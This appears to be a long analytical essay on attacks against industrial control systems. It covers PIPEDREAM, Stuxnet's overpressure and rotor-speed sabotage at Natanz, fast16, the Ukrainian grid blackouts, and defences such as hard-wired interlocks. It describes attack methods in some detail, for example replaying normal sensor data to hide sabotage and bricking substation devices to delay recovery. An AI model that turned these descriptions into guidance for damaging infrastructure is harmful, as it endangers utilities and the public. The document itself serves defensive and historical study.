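In 2022, investigators found a set of tools much like the ones Langner had predicted. Dragos' white paper *PIPEDREAM*, published that April, describes a modular toolkit for finding, manipulating and disabling industrial controllers. Dragos was confident that a state-backed group had built it and had not yet used it to disrupt or destroy anything. Its modules targeted equipment from Schneider Electric and Omron. Some of that equipment ran on a software component that hundreds of other suppliers also use, so the developers could probably have extended the toolkit to many more suppliers' equipment. Like Stuxnet's makers, they relied on the equipment's normal functions and did not need flaws in it.

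The tools were also easy to use, so Dragos inferred that the developers expected less knowledgeable people to operate them. *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022), a joint US government advisory from CISA and three other agencies, similarly warned that the modules let "lower-skilled cyber actors" imitate more skilled ones. But it said the tools work only after attackers have got into the OT network, and Dragos thought the group would need other teams to get it in.

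The attackers behind PIPEDREAM also learned from earlier attacks. S&P Global (2022) reported that one component was essentially an improved version of the malware used against Kyiv's power supply in 2016, and that Dragos had never before seen one such group learn from another. A Dragos analyst told S&P Global that this component "could be turned into an automated destructive capability". That would take further work, and the white paper calls PIPEDREAM a toolkit rather than a complete attack.

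The small town's water tank shows what that further work would involve. If the PLC were a supported model, the toolkit could find it on the network, try to guess its password, and read or change its stored values. It could do the same at any plant with the same controller. The attacker would still have to learn which value starts the pump, how long the tank takes to overflow, and that a separate cut-off will stop the pump anyway. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska (2022), security analysts at Mandiant, made a similar distinction in *INCONTROLLER*, Mandiant's name for the same toolkit. They called it reusable and extensible, but thought that attackers would almost certainly customize it and that its developers might have built the existing modules with a specific site in mind.

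An attacker could cause some serious harm without such study, or even without knowing what the controllers were connected to. Dragos warned that the tools could disable controllers so thoroughly that the owner might have to return them to the manufacturer, which is arguably lasting harm to equipment. Breaking the pumps, vessels and turbines would be harder. Dragos noted that even if attackers reprogrammed a plant's safety controllers, mechanical fail-safes might still protect it, and the remaining danger would depend on how that plant was built.

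### Where the argument could fail

Langner's view implies that attacks take less work with repetition. It would be wrong if each new plant took as long to learn as the last. This could happen even with standard controllers, because two factories that make the same product for the same company can have very different control systems, as Cary and Cebul point out. They therefore expected attacks that transfer between sites to be disruptive, not destructive. A good test would be to follow one group through several attacks in the same industry and see whether its preparation time fell. The two Ukrainian blackouts are a weak test, because the attackers may have spent some of the time between them waiting.

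The view would also fail if software could automate only the easier parts of the job. SABOT and the 2022 method both start after the attacker has gained access, and neither has to defeat a safety system. If causing physical damage usually requires trials on matching equipment, as Stuxnet did, attackers would still face that large expense even with better software. They could avoid it by attacking many plants at once and tolerating failures, but only if they could enter all the plants without being caught. Langner thought it mattered less if early failures warned other owners, since those owners might need well over a year to protect similar plants.

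Langner wrote in 2013 that attacks inspired by Stuxnet would "almost definitely occur", that engineers with the right skills were easy to recruit, and that copycats could hit civilian infrastructure without a state's resources. Thirteen years later, few attacks have broken any equipment. Perhaps the tools needed longer to mature, as PIPEDREAM's appearance in 2022 might suggest, but in that case the skills were scarcer in 2013 than Langner believed. If skilled engineers were easy to recruit, something other than a lack of skill has been holding attackers back, and AI that makes the skill even easier to acquire may not change much. Langner wrote at the time that "we simply don't know" why America's adversaries had not already tried.

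## The case that intent and plant design matter more than attacker ignorance

A shortage of skill is only one possible reason why so few attackers have followed Stuxnet's example. The people who could damage a plant may rarely want to, or most plants may be able to survive an attempt because relief valves, cut-off switches and human operators limit the harm however much the attacker knows. Kello, who asked where all the nuclear attacks were, thinks states may be holding back. The security company Waterfall takes a similar view, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester argues that criminals have little reason to cause physical harm. The argument about plant design comes mostly from engineers, particularly at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

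### Why capable attackers might hold back

Criminals have the simplest reason to avoid destructive attacks. Paddy Harrington of Forrester, quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, says that organized gangs want money and that hurting people is bad for business. Incident counts fit this explanation. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, found 57 publicly reported attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, and attribute most of them to ransomware. Their count includes attacks that affected only office computers if production or transport suffered. In earlier years, only about 30% of the attacks they counted caused their effects by compromising control equipment. In the others, the plant depended on an office system that had failed, the owner stopped production as a precaution, or the attack had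 crippled a supplier or customer. A gang that can halt a factory by encrypting its office servers gains little by learning how the machines work.

Fear of retaliation probably restrains governments, according to TechTarget. Ginter and colleagues give a different reason. Once a state uses an expensive tool, defenders study it, fix the flaws it relied on and learn to detect it. State teams therefore choose the cheapest method that will work and keep better ones in reserve. Ginter and colleagues conclude that states "are almost certainly more capable than their historic attacks indicate".

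Some evidence suggests that states keep such abilities for a war. Ginter and colleagues report that in 2025 an American military cyberattack stopped Iran from launching anti-aircraft missiles while American bombers were in its airspace. Earlier, research for Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* revealed an American plan called Nitro Zeus, which would have used implants in Iranian networks to disrupt communications, the power grid and other vital systems. But the 2025 attack involved air defences rather than an industrial plant, and the existence of the Nitro Zeus plan does not prove that it would have worked.

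Outside observers can't easily tell whether attackers are holding back or lack the ability to do more. This is a particular problem for the argument from thrift, which treats the simplicity of known attacks as a sign of hidden strength, because attackers with nothing better would also use simple methods. Waterfall, where Ginter works, sells hardware for protecting industrial networks, so it benefits when owners assume the worst. PIPEDREAM is also ambiguous, since its developers may have held it back or may not have finished the work needed to use it against a particular plant.

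The best way to tell whether intent or ability limits attackers is to look at those who clearly wanted to do harm. Russian hackers had a strong motive in Ukraine and were willing to cause blackouts there, yet their two attacks on the grid took a long time to prepare and cut the power for only hours. Moscow may have wanted to send a warning rather than do lasting damage. Even so, the Ukrainian cases suggest that these attackers were limited by ability as well as intent.

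Intent can also change faster than skill. Dragos, quoted by TechTarget, believes that several groups now have instructions to prepare for attacks. Some people already want to cause physical harm. Hacktivists, who are politically motivated amateurs, opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in 2025 and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant, in both cases through controls the owners had exposed to the internet. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that AI will let "anyone determined enough" learn how a plant's control loops work. If restraint is the main barrier, more skill may change little for states and ransomware gangs but could change a good deal for hacktivists, who already have the intent.

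### Protections that a network command cannot change

*Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) describes Idaho National Laboratory's approach, called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers first identify which failures would be catastrophic, then look for places where a digital fault or attack could start one. They consider remedies in an order borrowed from workplace safety. The best remedy is to remove the digital function, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. If neither is practical, engineers add a physical safeguard, such as a manual override, which must not depend on a digital mechanism. Written procedures are cheaper but less effective.

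A training exercise for a water pumping station shows how designing a plant to limit damage differs from ordinary security. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024), the station's owner is considering a cloud service to monitor and control the pumps. The software is up to date, the cloud company is reputable and the traffic is encrypted. The engineers then suppose that an attacker gets through anyway and switches the pumps on and off so fast that they break, putting the station out of service for 18 months. Lampe and Wright say the ideal protection should obey physics, have no digital or network connection, be visible on site and work alongside existing protections. Their example is a timer relay, a small device in the pump's wiring that can enforce a pause between starts. They also prefer a pump with a plain on/off relay to one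 with a networked variable-speed drive. The station doesn't need variable speed, and the drive would give an attacker more to manipulate.

The small town's water tank could have protections of several kinds:

| Protection | What it does | Can an attacker change it over the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop level in the PLC | Stops the pump at 80% | Yes |
| Alarm on the operators' screen | Warns staff of a high level | Yes |
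| Cut-off in a networked safety controller | Stops the pump near the brim | Yes, if the attacker can reprogram that controller |
| Level switch in the pump's power circuit | Stops the pump near the brim | No |
| Timer relay set by a dial | Prevents rapid restarts | No |
| Overflow pipe | Carries excess water away | No |
| Worker with a hand switch | Stops the pump | No, but someone has to notice the problem and be there |

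The level switch in the power circuit is a hard-wired interlock, so the wiring itself stops the pump without relying on a program. Other plants have mechanical equivalents, such as a relief valve that opens when pressure overcomes a spring, or a mechanical trip that shuts down a turbine when its shaft spins too fast. If the tank had the hard-wired switch, the relay and the pipe, an attacker who knew everything about it could still turn the pump off and leave the town without water, but could not overfill the tank or wreck the pump with rapid restarts.

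Each protective device blocks only the kind of harm its designer thought of. The timer relay, for instance, does not protect a pump that is running dry. An attacker who understands the plant well can look for harm that nobody planned for, so physical protections often increase the process knowledge an attack needs.

These devices also need maintenance. At Buncefield, a missing padlock was enough to disable the high-level switch. Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, discuss a large battery whose digital controls disconnect any module that gets too hot. An attacker who raised the temperature limit could prevent the disconnection and increase the risk of a fire. They propose a separate thermostat, set somewhat higher, that disconnects the module through its own wiring, and they recommend that maintenance staff inspect it every season.

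### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security set out to show that a cyberattack could destroy large machinery. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* describes the target as a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with the grid. The testers repeatedly disconnected the generator and reconnected it out of step, and each time the grid wrenched it back into step. The generator began to smoke and was soon wrecked.

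The test, code-named Aurora, required knowledge of how generators and grids behave. It is often described as a demonstration of malware, but Joe Weiss, a control-system specialist who later worked on the remedy, objects in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* that damaging the generator took no code. The testers had full access to a machine they had chosen, so Aurora doesn't show how hard it would be for an intruder to reach one.

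Protective devices that keep a generator from reconnecting out of step were available, but the industry was slow to adopt them. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, first advised utilities about the problem in June 2007, according to SC Magazine. The following year, Congressman Jim Langevin condemned the industry's "half-hearted approach toward mitigation". NERC (2010) then issued a more detailed recommendation and required progress reports every six months until the work was complete. From December 2011, a Defense Department team offered the hardware to interested utilities. Weiss, who was on the team, writes that only two accepted. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* describes the remedy as relatively cheap and reports that "virtually no utilities have taken action".

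Some of this was ignorance. A report by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that most of the utility staff responsible for protection knew little about Aurora. *Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2010), a paper from a manufacturer of protective relays, adds that uncorroborated stories of cyberattacks had made the people best placed to prevent such attacks more sceptical. There were also technical objections. Control Global's *latest aurora information* mentions a study commissioned by the utility Dominion Virginia Power in 2011 that criticised the devices. Besides, Weiss's figure covers only one programme, and a utility could have reduced the danger by adjusting protection it already had. Aurora is still a problem for the argument from plant design. Engineers knew of the weakness, had seen a film of the consequences and had a remedy, but few utilities seem to have installed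 it.

### Digital protections and manual operation

Many protections that used to be mechanical now run on software. Wright and Sachs acknowledge that engineers like digital equipment because it is faster, more capable and cheaper to run than what it replaces. But the more a plant's protection depends on software, the more of it an attacker may be able to change, and the Triton attackers targeted a digital safety system. Even Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a database of engineered controls, includes "algorithmic" controls as well as physical ones, and owners who rely on an algorithm need to consider who could rewrite it.

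Older plants are hard to improve. Lampe and colleagues accept that adding protections to an existing site depends on its budget and on how much risk its owner will tolerate. Relief valves and cut-offs protect the pumps and vessels but not the controllers. Ginter and colleagues point out that many sites keep only a few spares for control equipment that is no longer sold. If an attacker permanently disabled most of the controllers of one type, the plant could be down for weeks or months while engineers installed modern ones, and staff would have to run it by hand in the meantime, if possible.

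Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, which suggests that few sites could run manually for long. The widely repeated figure appears in a report on AI and industrial security that an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, published on 17 November 2026, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. SANS had published the survey of 696 people who work in industrial security a week earlier. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that the question was about safe production in critical processes without central control. Another 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know, which leaves about 11% who presumably said they were not capable or gave no answer, so the survey does not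 show that 85% of sites would fail.

All these answers are people's own estimates. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven security vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, sponsored the survey. SANS also asked a smaller group of senior executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office networks. All of those who answered expected production to continue, and 62% of them expected it to continue for a time on manual controls. The two questions differ, so the gap between executives and practitioners may be smaller than it looks.

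Earlier SANS surveys seem more encouraging. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61% of water facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. Neither figure is tied to a minimum duration, and a waterworks is probably easier to run by hand than a refinery. Many sites may therefore be able to run this way for a shift or a day but not be confident of continuing into a third day.

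Manual operation mainly shortens disruption. Ukrainian crews used it to restore power within hours in 2015, but no crew can run a pump that an attacker has destroyed. Manual operation also requires staff. In Lampe and Wright's example, a pumping station arranges contract staff for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency staffing. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Some plants can no longer run manually. When attackers twice disabled Russia's system for tracking animal products in 2025, some meat plants switched to printed certificates, but Ginter and colleagues report that others were so fully automated that they had to stop.

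## What Stuxnet's makers had to know and test

The enrichment plant at Natanz also had a system to protect its gas centrifuges, but it depended on digital controllers, and the earlier of Stuxnet's two attacks used that system to damage the centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall rotor to separate out the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas a little further. According to Langner, a cascade at Natanz then had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

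### Fragile rotors and an improvised safeguard

A centrifuge rotor spins about a thousand times a second in a near vacuum. The gas puts more stress on the rotor's wall when the rotor speeds up or more gas enters, and at a high enough pressure the gas turns solid. The rotor also vibrates at certain speeds below its normal one, so it can break whenever it speeds up or slows down through them.

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was worse than most. It came from an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. Iran could tolerate this because it built centrifuges faster than they broke.

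Iran still had to keep a cascade running while individual machines failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the Cascade Protection System closed valves that cut it off from the shared pipes, and staff could replace it without stopping the others. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure on the rest, so Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve to let out the surplus gas. Langner describes this as a workaround on top of a workaround, and thinks Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without it. Controllers that an attacker could reprogram operated all of these valves.

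### Two attacks on the same rotors

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. The malware took over the protection system's controllers and isolated so many centrifuges that gas kept flowing into the others but could not get out. It also kept the exhaust valves shut. Meanwhile it replayed a recording of normal readings, which hid the rising pressure from the operators, their alarms and the plant's own control program.

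This took very detailed knowledge of the plant, as Langner points out. The exhaust valves had their own small pressure controllers, which would have opened the valves as the pressure rose, so the attackers had to make those controllers misread the pressure too. They also had to falsify the readings from sensors where gas entered and left the cascade, or the system would have shut off the gas supply and raised an alarm.

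The attackers also had to know how much strain would cause catastrophic damage, because the malware monitored the centrifuges during an attack and stopped before that point. Langner infers that the aim was to wear out the rotors so that they broke early, which Iran's engineers would mistake for their usual problems. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that the attack affected only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The institute does not know why, but notes that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

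The later attack, which appeared in 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors through the motor controllers. It ran the rotors too fast for a short time, and on another occasion slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Its makers had to know which speeds were harmful and how to command the motors, but they needed to know much less about the plant's piping and pressure. They also left the protection system alone, so it would still isolate any centrifuge whose rotor broke.

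Accounts differ on how the later attack fooled the operators. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, said that both versions replayed recorded data. Langner, who analyzed the code, says that only the earlier overpressure attack did. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a display that had stopped updating would have looked right anyway. Langner considers the later attack crude. Engineers who examined the controllers closely would have found it eventually, and staff who took off their ear protection could have heard the rotors slow down.

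Nobody outside the operation knows why Stuxnet's makers moved to a simpler method. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), the security company Symantec's analysis of the earlier version, suggests that the overpressure attack had not fully met its makers' goals. Langner also points out that a change in the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade would have made that attack useless, and that Iran did make such changes over time. Detailed process knowledge can go out of date, and the rotor-speed attack depended on less of it.

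### Where the knowledge came from

No public document records how the makers learned what they knew. The table lists their most likely sources, inferred from the code and from what was public at the time.

| Knowledge | Public | Probably from an insider or stolen files | Probably from experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge physics | That rotors are fragile; the IR-1's normal speed | Details of Iran's own machines | How rotors respond to each attack |
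| Plant layout | Names of some sections of the plant | Arrangement of stages, valves and sensors | Little |
| Controller configuration | How Siemens controllers work in general | Which models Iran used and how its engineers labelled devices | Whether the attack code ran reliably on them |
| What operators see | Some screens, from 2008 | Screens and alarms before then | Whether false readings looked normal |

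The physics of the centrifuges was the most public part of what Stuxnet's makers had to know. Khan had disclosed the centrifuges' normal speed in a 2004 confession, and their design had begun in Europe, so Western governments could probably learn about the physics without going to Iran.

The layout was harder to find out. Langner's team later reconstructed much of the plant from footage, but that footage cannot have been the makers' main source. The images Langner dates come from 2008 to 2012, whereas the sample of the overpressure version that reached a virus-scanning service in November 2007 already contained the number of stages and of centrifuges in each stage.

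Iran kept the details of its controllers secret even from the inspectors, according to Langner. Yet Stuxnet's makers knew how the plant's engineers named their equipment. McDonald and colleagues found that the malware searched the engineers' project files for the label of each valve and sensor, and used the labels to match each stored value to its device. Green and colleagues found such matching slow in their laboratory, but Stuxnet's makers had automated it for one plant. The code also allowed for several ways of writing the labels and three ways of numbering the centrifuges, perhaps because the makers expected Iran to change its conventions or had incomplete information.

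Stuxnet's code contains details that someone must have got from inside the plant or from its designers, and the usual explanation is an insider. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* summarizes a 2019 Yahoo News report that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer, who supplied data that helped the developers aim the code at the plant's systems. This account comes from journalism, but it is consistent with the details in the code.

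### The test cascade and the carrier

Stuxnet's makers probably tested their attacks on real centrifuges. Langner only inferred from the code that they had run such tests, with uranium gas in the centrifuges. Zetter told Congress that the attackers built a makeshift cascade from centrifuges of the same design and material as Iran's, and used it to see what the attack would do to the machines and to the enrichment process. Neither account names the site, but both say there were tests, and it is hard to see how else the makers could have learned to strain rotors without wrecking them.

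Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the malware in. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code of the overpressure version let it spread only through infected project files for Siemens' engineering software, which people might pass on by USB stick or email. Langner thinks contractors unknowingly carried the malware into the plant on infected laptops and USB sticks. Their computers were much less secure than the plant, and they were authorized to connect them to its controllers.

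Journalists have named two other candidates. In the Yahoo account, the Iranian engineer got in by posing as a mechanic, and either installed the malware from a USB stick or infected another engineer's system. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says de Volkskrant spent two years on the story and spoke to dozens of people involved, 19 of them from the Dutch security service. Summaries of the article disagree on when van Sabben died. DutchNews says it was two years after the sabotage, and SecurityWeek says two weeks.

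According to De Volkskrant, van Sabben brought the malware in on a water pump. SystemTek (2024) reports that Langner disputed this and that Michael Hayden, head of the CIA at the time, could not confirm it because the information was still classified. The account is also hard to reconcile with the 2007 code, unless the pump came with an infected project file that someone opened. But some versions of Stuxnet have never been found, and one of them may have spread differently.

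In all these accounts, a person with legitimate access to the plant carried the malware in, but the attackers may later have lost that help. The 2009 version could copy itself across networks and onto USB sticks, using several secret flaws in Windows, and Langner suggests that its makers could no longer reach the right people directly. This self-copying partly replaced the human carrier, but it also spread the malware far beyond Iran, and the new version's unusual behaviour led an antivirus company to find it in 2010.

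### Dating the preparation

Symantec's evidence suggests that the campaign began before 2006 or 2007, the estimated start dates. Somebody registered the servers for controlling the overpressure version on 3 November 2005. Iran was still setting up the plant then, O Murchu told the Jewish Journal, and the plant did not begin operating until 2007. Langner guesses that Iran designed the exhaust valve system between 2003 and 2006. The attackers may therefore have been studying a process that Iran's engineers had not finished.

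Learning the process and building the attack overlapped. For the overpressure version, the two together took up to two years, or longer if work began before the servers existed. The oldest rotor-speed version that Symantec recovered dates from 22 June 2009, about 19 months after someone submitted the overpressure version for scanning. Newer versions followed in March and April 2010.

The effort to gain access is harder to date. Zetter says Stuxnet is believed to have first infected systems at Natanz in late 2007, but no published source gives a date for the start of the search for a carrier.

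None of these sources identifies a period when Stuxnet's makers were waiting for a decision to act. Once installed, the malware attacked without further orders when conditions in the plant were suitable, so any political delay must have come before delivery. The makers may also have spent some of the time before 2007 waiting for Iran to build the target.

If Maschmeyer's figure of five years means 2005 to 2010, more than half of that time came after the overpressure version existed. Two years is a better estimate of how long a well-funded state needed to prepare its first attack on this plant, though it does not account for whatever the agencies involved already knew about Iran's programme.

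### Lost centrifuges and lost time

The usual figure for the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges, given by UPI (2013) and repeated by the chairman at the 2025 hearing. It is difficult to check because the IR-1 broke so often. Even without sabotage, a failure rate of ten percent a year would have cost Natanz about 400 of the roughly 4,000 centrifuges it was running in mid-2010.

Iran quickly replaced whatever centrifuges it lost. According to Langner, it had about 5,000 more in stock that summer. The Institute for Science and International Security found that output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed up in the following months. This increase hides any effect of the attack but does not rule one out, since the plant still produced far less than its centrifuges were designed to produce.

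Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Slayton puts the delay at less than three months and Langner at two years, while UPI reported a setback of several years. Langner does not dispute that Stuxnet failed to cut production much, so his estimate must rest on a comparison with what Iran might have produced if its engineers had not spent so long chasing faults they could not explain. Nobody can measure that, and Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges before Stuxnet arrived. The production record better supports a short delay.

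### Fast16

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, an analysis of another piece of sabotage software, whose main program dates from 2005, the year Stuxnet's servers were registered. The malware changed the results of engineering calculations but did not damage machinery.

Symantec's *Fast16* identified the calculations that the malware altered. The malware looked for two commercial programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It acted only on full simulations of high explosives compressing a material that, judging by its density, was uranium. This compression is a central problem in designing a nuclear weapon. The malware then reported a lower pressure than the program had calculated.

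Its developers had to understand weapons physics, how each program did its calculations, and the machine code that compilers produced from those programs. Symantec calls that combination unusual in any era and very unusual in 2005. The malware contained separate changes for up to ten versions of the software, so the developers probably followed the victims' updates for years.

Like Stuxnet's makers, the malware's developers had to consider what the victims would see. According to Security Affairs' *Fast16*, SentinelOne pointed out that repeating a calculation on a clean computer would have exposed the sabotage. The malware therefore spread to other machines on the same network so that they would give the same wrong answer. Symantec thinks an expert might still have noticed inconsistencies. The developers also seem to have added support for an older version of the targeted software after a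 newer one, perhaps because users puzzled by the results had gone back to it. Nobody knows whether the sabotage delayed any weapons programme.

It is also uncertain who made fast16 and who its target was. Its name appears in a leaked list written to warn hackers at the US National Security Agency about other software they might find on a target's computer. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne found evidence of a possible American origin. The list shows that the agency knew of fast16, but doesn't show that the agency wrote it. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026) considers Iran a plausible target, partly because Iranian scientists had publicly mentioned using LS-DYNA.

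Fast16 was as specialized as Stuxnet but must have been much easier to test. Its developers could presumably buy the programs it targeted, run a simulation with and without the malware, and compare the results the same day. They needed no uranium gas and did not have to get past a protection system.

### Information, materials and people

Much of the information Stuxnet's makers needed could be stored in files, such as controller manuals, project files, piping diagrams and pictures of the operators' screens. Anyone who had those files could have studied them anywhere, but obtaining them probably required an insider.

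To test Stuxnet, its makers needed physical resources, namely centrifuges, uranium gas and somewhere to run them. Langner may be right that the makers' method is reusable, but another attacker could not copy the test cascade from the malware. Calculation might have replaced some of the trials, but Zetter says that the material in Iran's centrifuges had defects, so a model based on the design alone might have been wrong about when they would break.

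The earlier attack relied throughout on people to deliver the malware, whether the carrier was a spy or a contractor who knew nothing about the attack. Fast16 also had to get onto its first computer, and no source explains how it did.

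## What the Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016 required

The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine needed nothing like Stuxnet's test cascade, because a power grid already contains equipment for cutting off customers. High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances, and regional distribution companies deliver it to homes and businesses at lower voltages. The lines meet at substations, where large switches called circuit breakers can disconnect a line or a transformer. Control room staff open and close the breakers remotely, for example before repairs, and small computers called protective relays open them automatically when the current becomes dangerous. Opening a breaker is therefore a routine command with an obvious result.

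Hackers opened breakers in Ukraine's power grid manually over a remote connection in December 2015, and used a program to do it in December 2016. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018), a Dragos analyst's study of the second attack, reports strong links between the groups responsible. These links and the shared target country allow an unusually direct comparison between manual and automated methods. The comparison is imperfect because the hackers attacked distribution companies in 2015 and the transmission system in 2016.

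### Working the operators' controls

Most public knowledge of the first attack comes from two documents. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is a US government alert from February 2016, updated in 2021 to blame Russian state hackers. It is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American team could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) is a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute. It adds other public reports and analysis by SANS specialists who had seen some of the technical data.

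The hackers got in by ordinary means. In about March 2015 they began emailing Microsoft Office documents to staff at three regional distribution companies. Anyone who opened one and enabled its macros, small programs inside the document, installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The hackers then stole passwords and logged in as employees. According to E-ISAC and SANS, they reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password, and had been inside the companies for more than six months when they cut the power. All three companies had found BlackEnergy on their computers. CISA, however, did not know whether it had played any part in the attack, and thought any similar program would have worked as well.

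On the afternoon of 23 December the hackers took control of the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers. Several people worked at once, and the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to several hours. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 disconnected substations across the three companies but suspect that the number was higher, and one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 of its own.

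Very little of this required electrical engineering. The hackers used the operators' own screens, and the software behind them turned each click into the correct message for the correct breaker. The distribution companies had already done the slow work of matching stored values to equipment for their own staff. The hackers also didn't need to find a weakness in the grid, because opening almost any breaker that supplies customers cuts some of them off.

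The hackers had to learn three different sets of control software, one for each company. The suppliers' names were available online, and months of access gave the hackers time to study how the operators worked. E-ISAC and SANS consider that the group's greatest strength was its long reconnaissance and its coordination across several sites, rather than its tools or technical expertise. On this account, the hackers spent much of their time learning how the companies ran their networks and comparatively little learning how electricity behaves.

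### Restoring power by hand

The hackers used more technical skill to slow the recovery. They overwrote the built-in software of devices that passed commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely even if they regained their computers. They also wiped computers and scheduled some backup power supplies to switch off. They flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, probably to frustrate customers, according to E-ISAC and SANS.

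E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the hackers tested these methods beforehand, probably on similar devices at their own premises. They infer this from how professionally the hackers ran the attack and how quickly they loaded the same altered software onto devices at several sites. No one has found the test equipment, but such testing requires little compared with Stuxnet's, because a hacker can buy a communications device and ruin it on a desk.

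The companies restored power within hours by having staff operate the breakers manually. This was possible because the hackers had disabled remote control of the grid but left the breakers, lines and transformers in working order. The control systems took much longer to recover. When CISA published its alert two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

No public account reports lasting damage to grid machinery, so the attack counts as disruption. The hackers did leave the communications devices beyond repair, but these were part of the grid's control equipment and are far easier to replace than a transformer. Still, an attacker who wanted a longer blackout could learn from 2015 that ruining many cheap devices at once delays recovery.

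E-ISAC and SANS rate the blackout's effect on the national power system as low, because a small share of Ukraine's consumers lost power for a short time. They add that the same methods would work elsewhere, though the consequences might differ. A utility with fewer field staff, or one that had stopped practising manual switching, would presumably have taken longer to restore power.

### Automating the blackout

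The second attack cut power at a transmission substation near Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, at 23:53 on 17 December 2016. Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to slides by Slowik (2018). ESET, the Slovak security company that first described the malware, reported that part of the capital lost power for an hour, close to Maschmeyer's figure of 75 minutes.

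ESET named the malware Industroyer and wrote in June 2017 that it had "most probably" been involved in the 2016 Kyiv blackout. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, published the same month and titled with the company's own name for the malware, stated that the hackers had used it there. Slowik later obtained logs that show the hackers copying it onto Ukrenergo's computers in the days before the blackout.

The 2016 malware did what the hackers had done by hand in 2015. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017) describes a launcher and four modules, each for a different protocol (a set of rules for the messages that grid equipment exchanges). At a preset time, the launcher started a module, which sent messages to open or close breakers. Another component later wiped the infected computers and deleted files that engineers would need to restore the control system.

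An automated attack program can run in a network with no outside connection and repeat commands faster than operators can reverse them, as Salazar, Castro and colleagues point out in *A Tale of Two Industroyers*. It can also act on many devices at a chosen moment without a person at each screen.

The developers of the 2016 malware needed the knowledge that the operators' software had supplied in 2015. They had to understand four protocols, some used between control rooms and substations and others inside a substation, and how equipment represents a breaker in each. They also had to know which project files mattered for recovery. Two of the four protocol modules could search for breakers automatically, but the other two needed a list of targets that someone had to compile for each site.

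In 2024, Salazar and colleagues ran the malware against simulated and real substation devices to see how general this knowledge was. One module worked on an ABB device but not reliably on Siemens devices. Even the ABB device responded only in a testing mode, so the developers had either set up the module for laboratory equipment or known that the target had left a device in that mode. The malware also deviated from the protocol standards in several ways, and its success may have depended on whether the victim's equipment tolerated those deviations. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the developers had apparently tested it only on equipment they knew the victim used.

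Dragos had warned that the hackers built the malware as a framework for attacking grids in other countries too. Both assessments can be true, because the launcher could be used anywhere and accept new modules, but the modules recovered in Kyiv would have needed more work before they could be used elsewhere. Slowik notes that North American utilities typically use a different protocol for the job that two of the four modules did.

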